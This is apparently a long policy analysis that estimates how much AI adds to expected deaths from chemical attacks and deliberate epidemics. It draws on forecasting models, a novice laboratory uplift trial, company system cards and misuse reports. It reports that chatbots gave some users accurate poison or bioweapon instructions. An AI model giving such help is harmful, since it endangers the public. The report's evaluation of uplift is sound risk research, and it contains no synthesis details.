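Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62. At that value, an epidemic with ten times the deaths is only about four times rarer. Of epidemics that kill at least 1 million people, 24% would kill at least 10 million and 6% at least 100 million. Each tenfold increase in deaths contributes about 2.4 times as much to the average death toll as the previous one, so the average depends almost entirely on the largest death toll assumed possible.

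Epidemic deaths have an upper limit, because no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore called the infinite mean only apparent. They transformed the data to include a limit of 7.7 billion deaths, the world's population in 2020, and got a mean of about 7 million deaths per epidemic. That is higher than the raw data's mean of 4.9 million because a sample of 72 epidemics probably lacks the worst cases that could occur.

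Álvaro Corral disputed the power law in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He fitted a log-normal distribution to the same 72 epidemics and found that it described them about as well. Data he simulated from the log-normal showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. In his tests, the power law held up only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. When he included smaller ones, the log-normal fitted significantly better. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate is also uncertain, since its standard error is 0.52 and it lies little more than one standard error from 1.

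A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean, but the one Corral fitted has a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, and more than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than the world contains. His distribution therefore needs an upper limit on deaths as much as the power law does. For estimating expected harm, the dispute over which distribution to use matters less than the point on which both sides agree, that a handful of extreme events account for most of the average.

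The average death toll in Righetti's sources also depends heavily on the most extreme epidemics. Most of the sources he compared implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he excluded epidemics that killed more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The 95th percentile of his own range is 10 million deaths, so the most extreme epidemics have little effect on his results. Replacing his mean toll of 2.5 million with Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million would nearly triple the expected harm.

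The average death toll from the historical record may be too high for a deliberate epidemic, because the record includes plagues from before modern medicine. The forecasters in the survey, especially the experts, also thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the record of natural epidemics implies. The average deliberate epidemic could plausibly kill anywhere from several hundred thousand to several million people.

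### Can history test the estimate?

If the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%, the chance of 50 years without one is about 93%. The 50-year record without such an epidemic fits the model, but it barely narrows Righetti's range, because the chance of such a record is 99% at the bottom of the range (0.02% a year) and 49% at the top (1.4% a year).

Fifty years also overstates the relevant record, because the model assumes techniques that have become widespread only in the past two decades or so. At 0.15% a year, the chance of 20 years without an epidemic is 97%. Another decade would add little evidence, because even if AI had already raised the yearly probability to 1.05%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic would still be 90%. Better evidence will have to come from the individual steps, especially from whether AI really helps people complete them.

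### The case for scepticism

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies available at the end of 2024 in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that they did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. One early study had reported that chatbots helped students plan an attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, an American research institute, gave some of its 45 participants a language model and the internet, and the rest only the internet. The plans made with a language model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 100 participants. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail to judge the finding.

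Those results are for AI models from 2023 and 2024, which are now far out of date. Peppin and colleagues also made a less dated argument, that information is only an early stage of an attack and an attacker also needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. They called for research on the whole chain of steps instead of on the information a model can provide. Righetti's model partly meets that need, though it still relies on expert guesses for several steps.

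Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism researcher, makes a historical argument for scepticism in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction, but the weapons terrorists made were crude and killed few people. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. A gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as died in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which the FBI blamed on a leading biological weapons researcher. Terrorists have generally preferred simple, reliable methods, so in Righetti's terms, R may be very low even among people who want to kill.

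Yet Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers that stopped earlier attackers. One of his reasons is that the warnings now come from the heads of AI companies instead of politicians. This is weak evidence, since those companies may gain from having their products seen as powerful. He also cites more direct findings. Former members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, told a researcher they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not weapons of mass destruction. A non-profit tested 27 AI models on questions about such weapons and judged that a third gave real assistance. These findings bear on whether attackers would use AI and how good its answers are, but not on whether they could carry out the work.

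### The dispute over hands-on skill

Much of the disagreement about L, the chance of success in the laboratory, concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, such as knowing by feel when a step is going wrong. If laboratory biology depends heavily on it, a novice may still be unable to do the work even with a chatbot that answers every question correctly. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that even a biology PhD would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online courses. The US National Academies had taken a middle position in 2018, judging the work feasible for someone with fairly common laboratory skills.

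Brent and McKelvey (2025), two researchers at RAND, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They pointed to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a virus and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, words can convey most of what a determined person needs.

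Their evidence shows that the barrier is lower than some assessments assume, but not how low it is. The Norwegian case involved an explosive, and one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed. Brent and McKelvey tested whether instructions were accurate, but only a laboratory experiment with novices can test whether a novice could carry them out.

### Trials with novices

Few studies have had novices do laboratory work, and the early ones were small or short. Most have tested knowledge and planning instead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a science background and 47 with one, and measured how much AI helped them on seven sets of biology problems. The problems consisted of written questions, multiple-choice questions and programming, all done on computers. A study like this can measure how much AI improves knowledge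 and planning, but it cannot settle the dispute over hands-on skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from the summer of 2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

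In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. AI seemed to help a little on other measures. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People who used the models more did not do better.

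The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues chose its size expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the core tasks, the statistical upper limit on the AI group's success rate is 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17%. That would be a rise of nearly 11 percentage points, so the null result does not quite exclude the 10-point rise set by Righetti's laboratory threshold.

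The comparison with Righetti's threshold is loose. Participants had an easier job than a real attacker would, because they received a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks. But they had only eight weeks, and the threshold allows three months. Newer models are also more capable than the ones in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

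With those cautions, the trial's results can be put into Righetti's model. If AI made everyone except biology PhDs 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nothing else changed, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from about 0.15% to 0.17%. At the upper limit of 2.62 times, it would be about 0.21%. Uplift of the size mid-2025 models seem to have provided would therefore add little to the risk, mainly because most of the baseline risk comes from people who already have the skills.

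The results surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, but the errors are a reason to be cautious about L in Righetti's model, which also relies on expert judgement of how novices would do in a laboratory.

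The forecasters changed their view of the overall danger only slightly after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their definition of such an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which would hardly be affected by help for novice attackers.

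Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group. Their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. Righetti's model is much more sensitive to AI assistance. His AI scenario adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly probability with a 10-point rise in laboratory success, half the 20-point gap in the hypothetical trial. Part of the difference comes from his other assumptions, that AI also helps with planning and that more people try. The forecasters expected the trial's results to change slowly, with median forecasts of 7% success in the AI group in a 2026 repeat and 11% by 2030.

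## Estimating what AI adds to chemical attacks

Righetti's model of AI-assisted epidemics has no well-known chemical counterpart. But chemical attacks, unlike epidemics started by terrorists, have a record long enough to give a baseline, which is about 19 deaths a year. A rough estimate of what AI adds can start from that baseline and account for how much AI might raise each part of it.

### Three factors and an illustration

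The yearly toll is the product of three numbers:

Expected deaths per year = attempts per year × success rate × deaths per success

The Global Terrorism Database records about 7.1 chemical attacks a year. In START's data, 65 of 284 ideological attacks killed at least one person, which gives a success rate of about 23% if success is defined that way. At that rate, 19 deaths a year works out to an average of about 12 per successful attack. The split between success rate and deaths per success is approximate, because the 23% comes from a different database and includes some biological attacks, but a different split would not change the total of 19.

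Suppose AI doubled all three numbers. There would be about 14 attempts a year, 46% would succeed, and each success would kill about 23 people. The toll would rise eightfold, from 19 to about 150 deaths a year. These doublings are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts.

| AI raises each factor by | Toll multiplied by | Deaths per year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 25 | 6 |
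| 25% | 2.0 | 37 | 18 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 64 | 45 |
| 100% | 8 | 152 | 133 |

Small increases add up quickly when they multiply. Raising each factor by a quarter nearly doubles the toll.

However, the factors may not all rise together. If AI encouraged less capable people to try, there would be more attempts but a smaller share might succeed. The success rate also cannot go above 100%, so AI could raise it about fourfold at most.

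A bigger problem is that the illustration applies the same increase to every kind of attack, even those with acid or tear gas. Suppose AI helps only with nerve agents, which DeLuca and colleagues found were used in 1.2% of attacks after September 11, 2001. At 7.1 attacks a year, that is about one nerve-agent attack every 12 years. If each killed 13 people, as the Tokyo subway attack did, the baseline would be about one death a year, and an eightfold increase would add about 8 deaths a year instead of 133.

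The illustration could also be far too low, because it scales up past attacks and AI might make possible an attack worse than any of them. If AI added a 1% yearly chance of a chemical attack that killed 5,000 people, expected harm would rise by 50 deaths a year, while a 0.1% chance would add five. The historical record is not enough to tell which probability is closer to the truth, so a single guess about a rare attack could outweigh everything else in the estimate.

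### What people have asked chatbots

The most direct evidence on attempts comes from AI companies, which can see some of what their users ask. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons, according to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), a summary of the investigation.

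"Poisons" covers more than synthetic chemicals. Some of the requests were about ricin, a plant toxin, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). With non-contagious toxins counted as chemical, most of the requests were probably chemical.

It is unclear what period the requests cover. Pearl places them in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that they were made since that summer. The same number of requests would mean a much higher rate over three months than over a year.

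Experts on biology and terrorism who reviewed the exchanges judged some of them highly accurate, and OpenAI employees thought high school students could follow some of the instructions. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the newspaper that it refers requests to the police when it sees a credible, real-world danger. This suggests that it saw none in these cases, though it may have been wrong.

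The number of requests chatbots get about poisons is a poor measure of how many people attempt attacks. People ask out of curiosity, for a novel or a class, or to see whether the chatbot will refuse. Someone who does intend harm still has to obtain materials, do the work and go through with the attack.

"Hundreds" means at least 200 people, so more than 100 of them probably asked about poisons. The databases of terrorist and criminal attacks together suggest about 11 chemical attacks a year worldwide. On these rough figures, even if the person behind each attack had asked ChatGPT first, about nine in ten of the people asking would not have attacked anyone.

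The count also misses attackers who use another company's model, or who run a freely downloadable one on a private computer, where no company can see the questions. Pearl suggests that abilities now confined to the leading models could reach uncensored models in perhaps two years. If that happens, requests to ChatGPT could fall even as the danger grows.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a different impression. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its seven categories include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. Routine questions about known poisons could still be common among Anthropic's users, because the company chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. OpenAI, by contrast, was describing the bulk of the requests it had found.

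The biological cases show how hard it is to judge intent, even from the full request. In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate.

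START's record of plots is probably a better guide to how many attempts AI could add. If AI had turned every chemical plot in START's ideological data into an attack, there would have been about 456 chemical attacks instead of 237, or 1.9 times as many. For biological plots, there would have been about 132 attacks instead of 28, or 4.7 times as many, so AI could increase chemical attacks by a smaller proportion.

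Even 1.9 is too high for the plots on record, because the police stopped some of them and a chatbot would not have changed that. For attempts to double, some would therefore have to come from people who currently never start a plot. Researchers might identify some of these people from their requests to chatbots, but only by following up to learn what they did next.

### Knowledge, materials and the success rate

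How much AI could raise the success rate depends on why attackers fail. In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jogalekar (2025) argues that access to materials has been the main obstacle to making nerve agents. Police have uncovered more than a dozen ricin plots in about two decades, but he knows of no publicly documented case of an amateur trying to make a nerve agent. He attributes the difference to strict controls on the starting materials, not to a lack of chemical knowledge.

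He thinks AI is now weakening those controls. International lists of restricted chemicals change slowly. The treaty's list did not include Novichok, a type of nerve agent, until 27 months after its first use. Software can search possible chemicals much faster than governments can update a list. In his view, this makes nerve-agent attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable."

The argument is plausible, but Jogalekar gives no probabilities and cites no case in which someone got around the controls in this way. Someone would still have to make the substance after designing it, and he does not think AI will necessarily lead to a wave of home laboratories and mass casualties. He worries that even a few more successful attacks could badly disrupt a country's politics.

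If he is right about the obstacle, a chatbot that only explains chemistry would add little, because attackers did not lack knowledge. Suppose that lack of knowledge and lack of materials each stop half of all attempts. The success rate is then 25%, close to the 23% in the illustration, and an AI system that removed the knowledge barrier entirely would double it. But if the materials barrier stops three quarters of attempts and the knowledge barrier stops almost none, the same system would barely change the success rate. The effect of AI would then depend on whether it makes materials easier to get.

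The OPCW's advisers give knowledge a larger role. The organisation asked 15 scientists and industry experts to study AI for a year, and published their findings as *Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. They explain that making highly toxic chemicals used to require extensive tacit knowledge as well as materials, specialised equipment and suppliers. AI tools that plan chemical synthesis can now do some of the work that depended on experience. The group concludes that misuse of these tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals.

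The group also considers how AI might affect physical barriers. Some companies run automated laboratories that carry out experiments customers order over the internet. The group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. If a customer never handles the chemicals, authorities who watch for suspicious purchases may see only part of the activity. For now, automated laboratories are most common in advanced research. The group recommends that the OPCW monitor them, work with the companies that sell AI chemistry tools and list warning signs of misuse.

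The group does not estimate how much more often attackers would succeed. Its findings support the view that the success rate could rise, but not any particular figure, let alone a doubling. Much of its work concerns how the OPCW could use AI, for example to check governments' declarations and train inspectors.

Known cases of AI helping violent groups have been less dramatic. Pearl describes most of the alleged help from chatbots as general advice and encouragement. In one case, members of Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl thinks a good book would probably have helped them just as much.

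The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create new danger or only make existing information easier to find. Easier searching could still help an impatient attacker, but it would do little for one stuck at a later step.

### Deaths per successful attack

There is even less evidence on whether AI would make a successful attack deadlier. Much of the concern comes from a 2022 experiment in which Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues adapted an AI model for drug discovery to look for harmful molecules instead of avoiding them. The model generated tens of thousands that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some related to known weapons.

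The experiment shows that AI can find candidates quickly. This may not make attacks deadlier, because the experiment made predictions rather than testing real substances, and existing agents are already extremely toxic. Aum Shinrikyo already had a highly toxic agent in sarin, so something else limited the toll of its attack. New agents could matter more if hospitals and detectors failed to recognise them.

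AI may also help defenders. According to the OPCW, models that predict a chemical's properties could help inspectors recognise substances missing from their reference libraries, and AI methods for developing drugs could speed up work on treatments. AI simulations could let emergency crews practise for a chemical incident. Faster detection and better treatment would reduce deaths per successful attack, whether or not the attacker had used AI.

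The doubling of deaths per success is therefore the hardest of the illustration's three doublings to justify. If deaths per success stayed the same while the other two factors doubled, the toll would be 76 a year instead of about 150. If better defences cut deaths per success by a quarter, it would be 57.

### How companies test for chemical help

Better estimates will need tests of how AI models can help a chemical attacker, but these tests are much less extensive than the biological ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Claude Mythos Preview and its safety tests, has only one paragraph on chemical testing. Anthropic gave this model to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Two experts with experience in chemical weapons defence examined what the model could do, and Anthropic describes their findings as qualitative and similar to those of its biology experts.

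The biological results take up about eight pages and include reviews by outside experts, two uplift trials and several automated tests. In one trial, participants used the model to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. In the other, biology PhDs tried to construct catastrophic scenarios, and none produced a plan free of critical flaws. Anthropic can compare the numbers from trials like these with the results for earlier models. Two experts' impressions provide no such number, and they cannot show how much opinion would vary among a larger group.

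Anthropic also applies different safeguards to the two. For chemicals, it monitors use and blocks high-priority content that has no legitimate purpose. For biology, it goes further in more recent models such as Claude Fable 5, restricting many questions that could serve either medicine or weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago. The company explained that it could no longer rule out that its current models would help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

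The details of the chemical testing are from April 2026, and Anthropic may have expanded the testing for later models. But they cover the model Anthropic considered its most capable at the time, and they leave almost no measured evidence for the chemical success rate.

Outside researchers have written chemical tests too. The newsletter writer osint4cbrne lists several in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, including one with more than 30,000 prompts on chemical properties, legal status and synthesis. The tests mostly check whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it, or refuses to discuss it. A high score shows that a model has knowledge an attacker might want, but not that it would help a person more than a search engine would.

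### Can biological tests stand in for chemical ones?

According to osint4cbrne, OpenAI puts biological and chemical abilities in one category and uses biological tests to decide whether a model has reached its high-risk thresholds. Osint4cbrne argues that biological tests can stand in for a full set of chemical tests only as long as the two abilities rise together. Chemical weapons involve different materials, equipment and suppliers, so a model could become much more useful to a chemical attacker without a similar rise in its biology scores.

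Some evidence supports using biological tests as a stand-in for chemical ones. A model that becomes better at planning experiments and finding mistakes will probably improve in both sciences. The two chemical experts who examined Claude Mythos Preview also reached conclusions similar to those of the biology experts, though two people's views of one model are limited evidence.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI rated its GPT-5 model as high-risk because it might help people with little education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder, and lowered the rating that autumn. Yet most of the worrying ChatGPT requests that OpenAI found were about poisons. If biological tests determine the rating, a company could relax its safeguards because of those tests while most worrying requests are still about poisons.

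If some chemical attacks are easier than biological ones, a less capable model may be enough to give dangerous help with them, and a warning threshold set for biology would be reached too late. But if an attack is already easy without AI, even a very capable model adds little. Only testing models on chemical tasks can show which is true for a given kind of attack.

osint4cbrne presents the criticism of biological stand-ins as a conclusion of the OPCW's report, but the commentary cited for it dates from November 2025, four months before the report came out. OPCW's advisers make a milder point. They discuss a proposal to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, note that it focuses mainly on biology, and suggest that similar tests may be useful for AI chemistry tools.

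The main reply is that biology should come first when experts and time are scarce, because its worst case is larger. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a trained biologist, has called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" because of its destructive potential and the difficulty of defending against it. Even osint4cbrne considers this a defensible reason for having started with biology.

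It is a good reason for the order of testing, but not for stopping at two chemical experts. Anthropic would probably learn more from two more chemical experts than from two more biologists, because each extra test of the same kind usually adds less information than the one before. A single uplift trial in chemical planning would replace part of the guess about the success rate with a measurement. The trial could use harmless substitutes for the real agents, and Anthropic would not have to give up its biological trials.

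## Putting both risks on one scale

Recorded chemical attacks killed about 100 times as many people a year as biological attacks did. Righetti's forecast for epidemics started by lone attackers puts biological attacks ahead. His baseline of 2,000 deaths a year is about 100 times the recorded annual toll from chemical attacks, and his estimate with AI coaching, 14,000, is about 750 times that toll. The table also includes the illustration in which AI doubles the number of chemical attempts, their success rate and the deaths per success.

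| | Deaths per year | Approximate mean, if different | First figure as a multiple of the chemical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks, 1970–2018 | 0.2 | | 0.01 |
| Chemical attacks, 1970–2018 | 19 | | 1 |
| Chemical attacks, all three factors doubled | 152 | | 8 |
| Epidemics, Righetti's baseline | 2,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| Epidemics, reviewers' baseline | 2,000 | 14,000 | 100 |
| Epidemics, reviewers with AI coaching | 8,000 | 45,000 | 430 |
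| Epidemics, Righetti with AI coaching | 14,000 | 60,000 | 750 |

The epidemic figures in the first column are medians, but expected harm is a mean. The second column therefore gives rough means, calculated by treating each published range as log-normal. The means for the reviewers are the roughest, because each end of their range is the median of 11 people's answers.

Biological attacks have killed about one-hundredth as many people a year as chemical attacks, but Righetti's forecast for biological attacks is about 100 times the chemical record. That gap of about 10,000 times comes entirely from the possibility of an attack that causes an epidemic, which has never happened. The forecast leaves out the nine recorded deaths from biological attacks because those attacks were too small to count as epidemics in his model. Adding them would raise it by 0.2 deaths a year.

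If the forecast of 0.15% a year is right, most people would never see an epidemic started by a lone attacker, and a century has an 86% chance of passing without one. In such a century, chemical attacks would kill more people, about 1,900 at the recorded rate. But an average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, as many as chemical attacks would kill in about 130,000 years.

A second set of counts shows how little we can infer from the record about events it does not contain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used START's POICN database to set thresholds for an AI test at Amazon. It counted only plots with an apparent intent to release an agent.

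| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Plots | 387 | 89 |
| Agent used | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| 100 or more casualties | 11 (3%) | 0 |

None of the 89 biological plots in POICN caused 100 casualties, but the researchers needed a percentage above zero. They took 4% as a reasonable upper bound, based on the four plots that caused 10 or more casualties. The rule of three gives a similar limit of about 3.4%. By either method, the chance that a biological plot causes 100 casualties could be as high as the chance for a chemical plot. The count of zero also depends on POICN starting in 1990, which excludes the Rajneesh group's 1984 salmonella poisonings in the United States that made hundreds of people ill.

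### Break-even probabilities

Nobody knows the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic, but it is easy to calculate how high it would have to be to match the chemical toll. This is a break-even value, the value of an uncertain quantity at which two risks have equal expected harm:

Break-even probability = chemical deaths per year ÷ deaths per epidemic

| Average deaths per epidemic | To match 19 chemical deaths a year | To match 152 |
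|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 530 | 1 in 66 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 660 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2.5 million | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 7 million | 1 in 370,000 | 1 in 46,000 |

The 2.5 million figure is the average in Righetti's model, and the 7 million figure is Cirillo and Taleb's. The 300,000 figure comes from an appendix where Righetti describes the average natural epidemic, and it is well below the figure he uses in the model.

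His baseline probability of 0.15%, about 1 in 670, is 200 times the break-even value for an epidemic that kills 2.5 million. The bottom of his range, 1 in 5,000, is still 26 times that value. The two risks are about equal only if the death toll is also at the bottom of its range, since a 1 in 5,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is an expected 20 deaths a year.

Righetti warns that people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart, such as an event expected once in 1,000 years and one expected once in 10,000. A break-even value helps because an analyst only has to judge whether the true probability is higher or lower. For comparison, Righetti told his reviewers that the chance of an asteroid two kilometres wide hitting the Earth in a given year is 1 in a million. Someone who ranks the expected harm of chemical attacks, based on the historical record, above that of an epidemic killing 2.5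 million people must think such an epidemic is less than eight times as likely as the asteroid impact.

If the model is wrong, the error could be in the share of people who would attempt an attack. Righetti's figures imply that someone with a biology PhD attempts an epidemic attack about once every 22 years. If the share were 200 times lower in all three of his groups and nothing else changed, such attempts would come about 4,400 years apart. Bergen's argument that terrorists prefer simple weapons supports a lower rate, but hardly one that low, given that Aum Shinrikyo worked on several biological agents only three decades ago.

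The other candidate is the chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic today, which Righetti puts at 40%. Dividing that by 200 gives 0.2%, so a sceptic would have to be 99.8% sure that no suitable virus is known. Some respondents in the forecasting survey were very doubtful that one is, and anyone who shares that near-certainty can reasonably rank chemical attacks first. For anyone else to do so, several parameters would have to be too high at once. That is possible, since three parameters that are each six times too high would together inflate the result by a factor of 216.

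### The strongest chemical case

The estimate for chemical attacks should be generous too, because their record may also lack the worst events. If AI doubles all three factors, chemical attacks would kill about 150 people a year. If another chemical attack each decade kills 3,000 people, that adds 300 deaths a year, for a total of about 450.

This is a demanding assumption. No attack in the Global Terrorism Database came close to killing 3,000 people with a chemical, and Bhopal would count as a precedent only if it was sabotage. If chemical attacks that large had a 10% chance each year, the probability of seeing none in 49 years would have been only 0.6%. The assumption therefore holds only if AI, or something else, has made them much more likely than they were.

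Even so, 450 deaths a year is a little below the low end of the reviewers' range with AI coaching, which runs from 550 to 250,000. Their median of 8,000 is about 18 times as high. The low end is a 5th percentile, so the typical reviewer thought there was about a 5% chance that the right figure was below 550. Righetti's range starts at 1,200.

To reach 8,000 deaths a year, chemical attacks that kill 3,000 people would have to happen about 2.6 times a year instead of once a decade, or the one attack each decade would have to kill about 78,500. Righetti makes a similar calculation for biological attacks that do not spread. To exceed 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than 10 of these attacks would have to happen each year, each killing over 100 people. He finds this hard to imagine, particularly because governments would respond after the first few.

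The same reasoning applies to chemicals. Gupta and colleagues counted 11 chemical events with at least 100 casualties, or about one every three years, and casualties normally include the injured. Ten attacks a year would be about 30 times that rate, and each would have to kill 100 people instead of mostly injuring them. After several such attacks, hospitals would stock more antidotes and police would watch chemical suppliers more closely. One successful attack is enough to start an epidemic, so society would have no earlier attack to learn from.

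The strongest chemical case could still change the ranking if the epidemic estimate is at the low end. With an average toll of 300,000 and an annual probability of 0.15%, epidemics would cause 450 expected deaths a year, the same as the strongest chemical case. This comparison overstates the relative harm of chemical attacks, because only the chemical estimate includes the effect of AI. Righetti estimates that AI coaching would raise the probability of an epidemic to 1.05%, which would bring the expected toll to 3,150 deaths a year.

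### Capping the size of an event

Most of the expected harm from epidemics comes from their size. Suppose we count at most 10,000 deaths from any single event. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than that, so each one counts as 10,000. His baseline annual chance of 0.15% then gives 15 expected deaths a year, and AI coaching raises this to 105. The cap does not affect chemical attacks, since even the hypothetical one that kills 3,000 is below it.

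Without AI, chemical attacks now rank first, with 19 deaths against 15 for epidemics. With AI, the epidemic figure rises to 105. That is above the chemical record but below the 152 deaths in the illustration with doubled factors, which is the fairer comparison because it also includes AI. A policymaker who counted all events above 10,000 deaths as equally bad might therefore give priority to chemical attacks.

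The result is fragile, however, because 0.15% and 1.05% are medians. Treating Righetti's probability ranges as log-normal gives means of about 0.35% and 2.6%.

| Deaths per year | Cap of 10,000 | Cap of 100,000 | Chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, median probability | 15 | 150 | 19 |
| Without AI, mean probability | 35 | 350 | 19 |
| With AI, median probability | 105 | 1,050 | 152 |
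| With AI, mean probability | 260 | 2,600 | 152 |

Under the lower cap, epidemics again have higher expected harm than chemical attacks when the calculation uses means. With AI, they exceed the chemical illustration with doubled factors but not the strongest chemical case of 450. Under the higher cap, epidemics rank above chemical attacks in every row, and with AI they also exceed 450. A cap can therefore reverse the order only if it is close to 10,000 deaths or lower. With the median probability and no AI, the two risks are equal at a cap of about 12,500 deaths.

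Much higher caps barely change the comparison. In his instructions to reviewers, Righetti gave the example of an epidemic toll that usually falls between 100,000 and 10 million. The average was 2.7 million with no upper limit and 1.7 million when he cut the distribution off at 10 million. That reduction of about a third is small compared with a hundredfold gap.

### Comparing only what AI adds

Developers deciding what to test or block need to know how much difference AI makes. The next table shows each estimate with AI minus its baseline. These differences are approximate because the estimates are medians, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the difference.

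| Assumption about AI | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Chemical: AI helps only with nerve agents | 8 |
| Chemical: all three factors double | 133 |
| Chemical: the strongest case | 430 |
| Epidemics: uplift as measured in the 2026 laboratory trial | 360 |
| Epidemics: the six experts' medians | 2,000 |
| Epidemics: all 11 reviewers' medians | 6,000 |
| Epidemics: Righetti's medians | 12,000 |
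| Epidemics: Righetti's approximate means | 50,000 |

The fourth row uses the 1.4-fold improvement from Hong and colleagues' trial in Righetti's model, where it adds about 0.015 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. At an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is roughly 360 more deaths a year. Across the trial's 95% range, the estimate runs from about 240 fewer deaths a year to 1,500 more, so the trial does not establish that AI adds any harm.

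On that evidence, the gap between the two risks is much smaller than it is for total harm. The epidemic figure of 360 deaths is less than three times the figure in the chemical illustration and slightly below the strongest chemical case. But the epidemic figure reflects measured help from mid-2025 models with one part of the work, while the chemical figures assume that AI helps with every part.

To match 133 added chemical deaths, AI would have to raise the yearly probability of an epidemic by about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 19,000. The trial's central estimate is about three times this break-even increase, and the increase in Righetti's scenario with AI coaching is about 170 times as large.

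Walsh estimates the added harm another way, using an OpenAI trial in which graders scored participants' written plans out of 10 for accuracy at each of five stages of an attack. He treated the scores as probabilities of success and drew from them 10,000 times. For a hypothetical attack that would kill 100,000 people, he calculated 500 expected deaths if the attacker had only the internet and 1,700 if the attacker also had a chatbot.

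The increase of 1,200 is per attempt, so it cannot go directly into a table of deaths per year. One attempt every nine years would add 133 deaths a year, the same increase as doubling the three chemical factors. One attempt a century would add 12. Walsh meant the numbers as a demonstration. Writing an accurate plan is much easier than carrying it out, and the trial found no statistically significant uplift.

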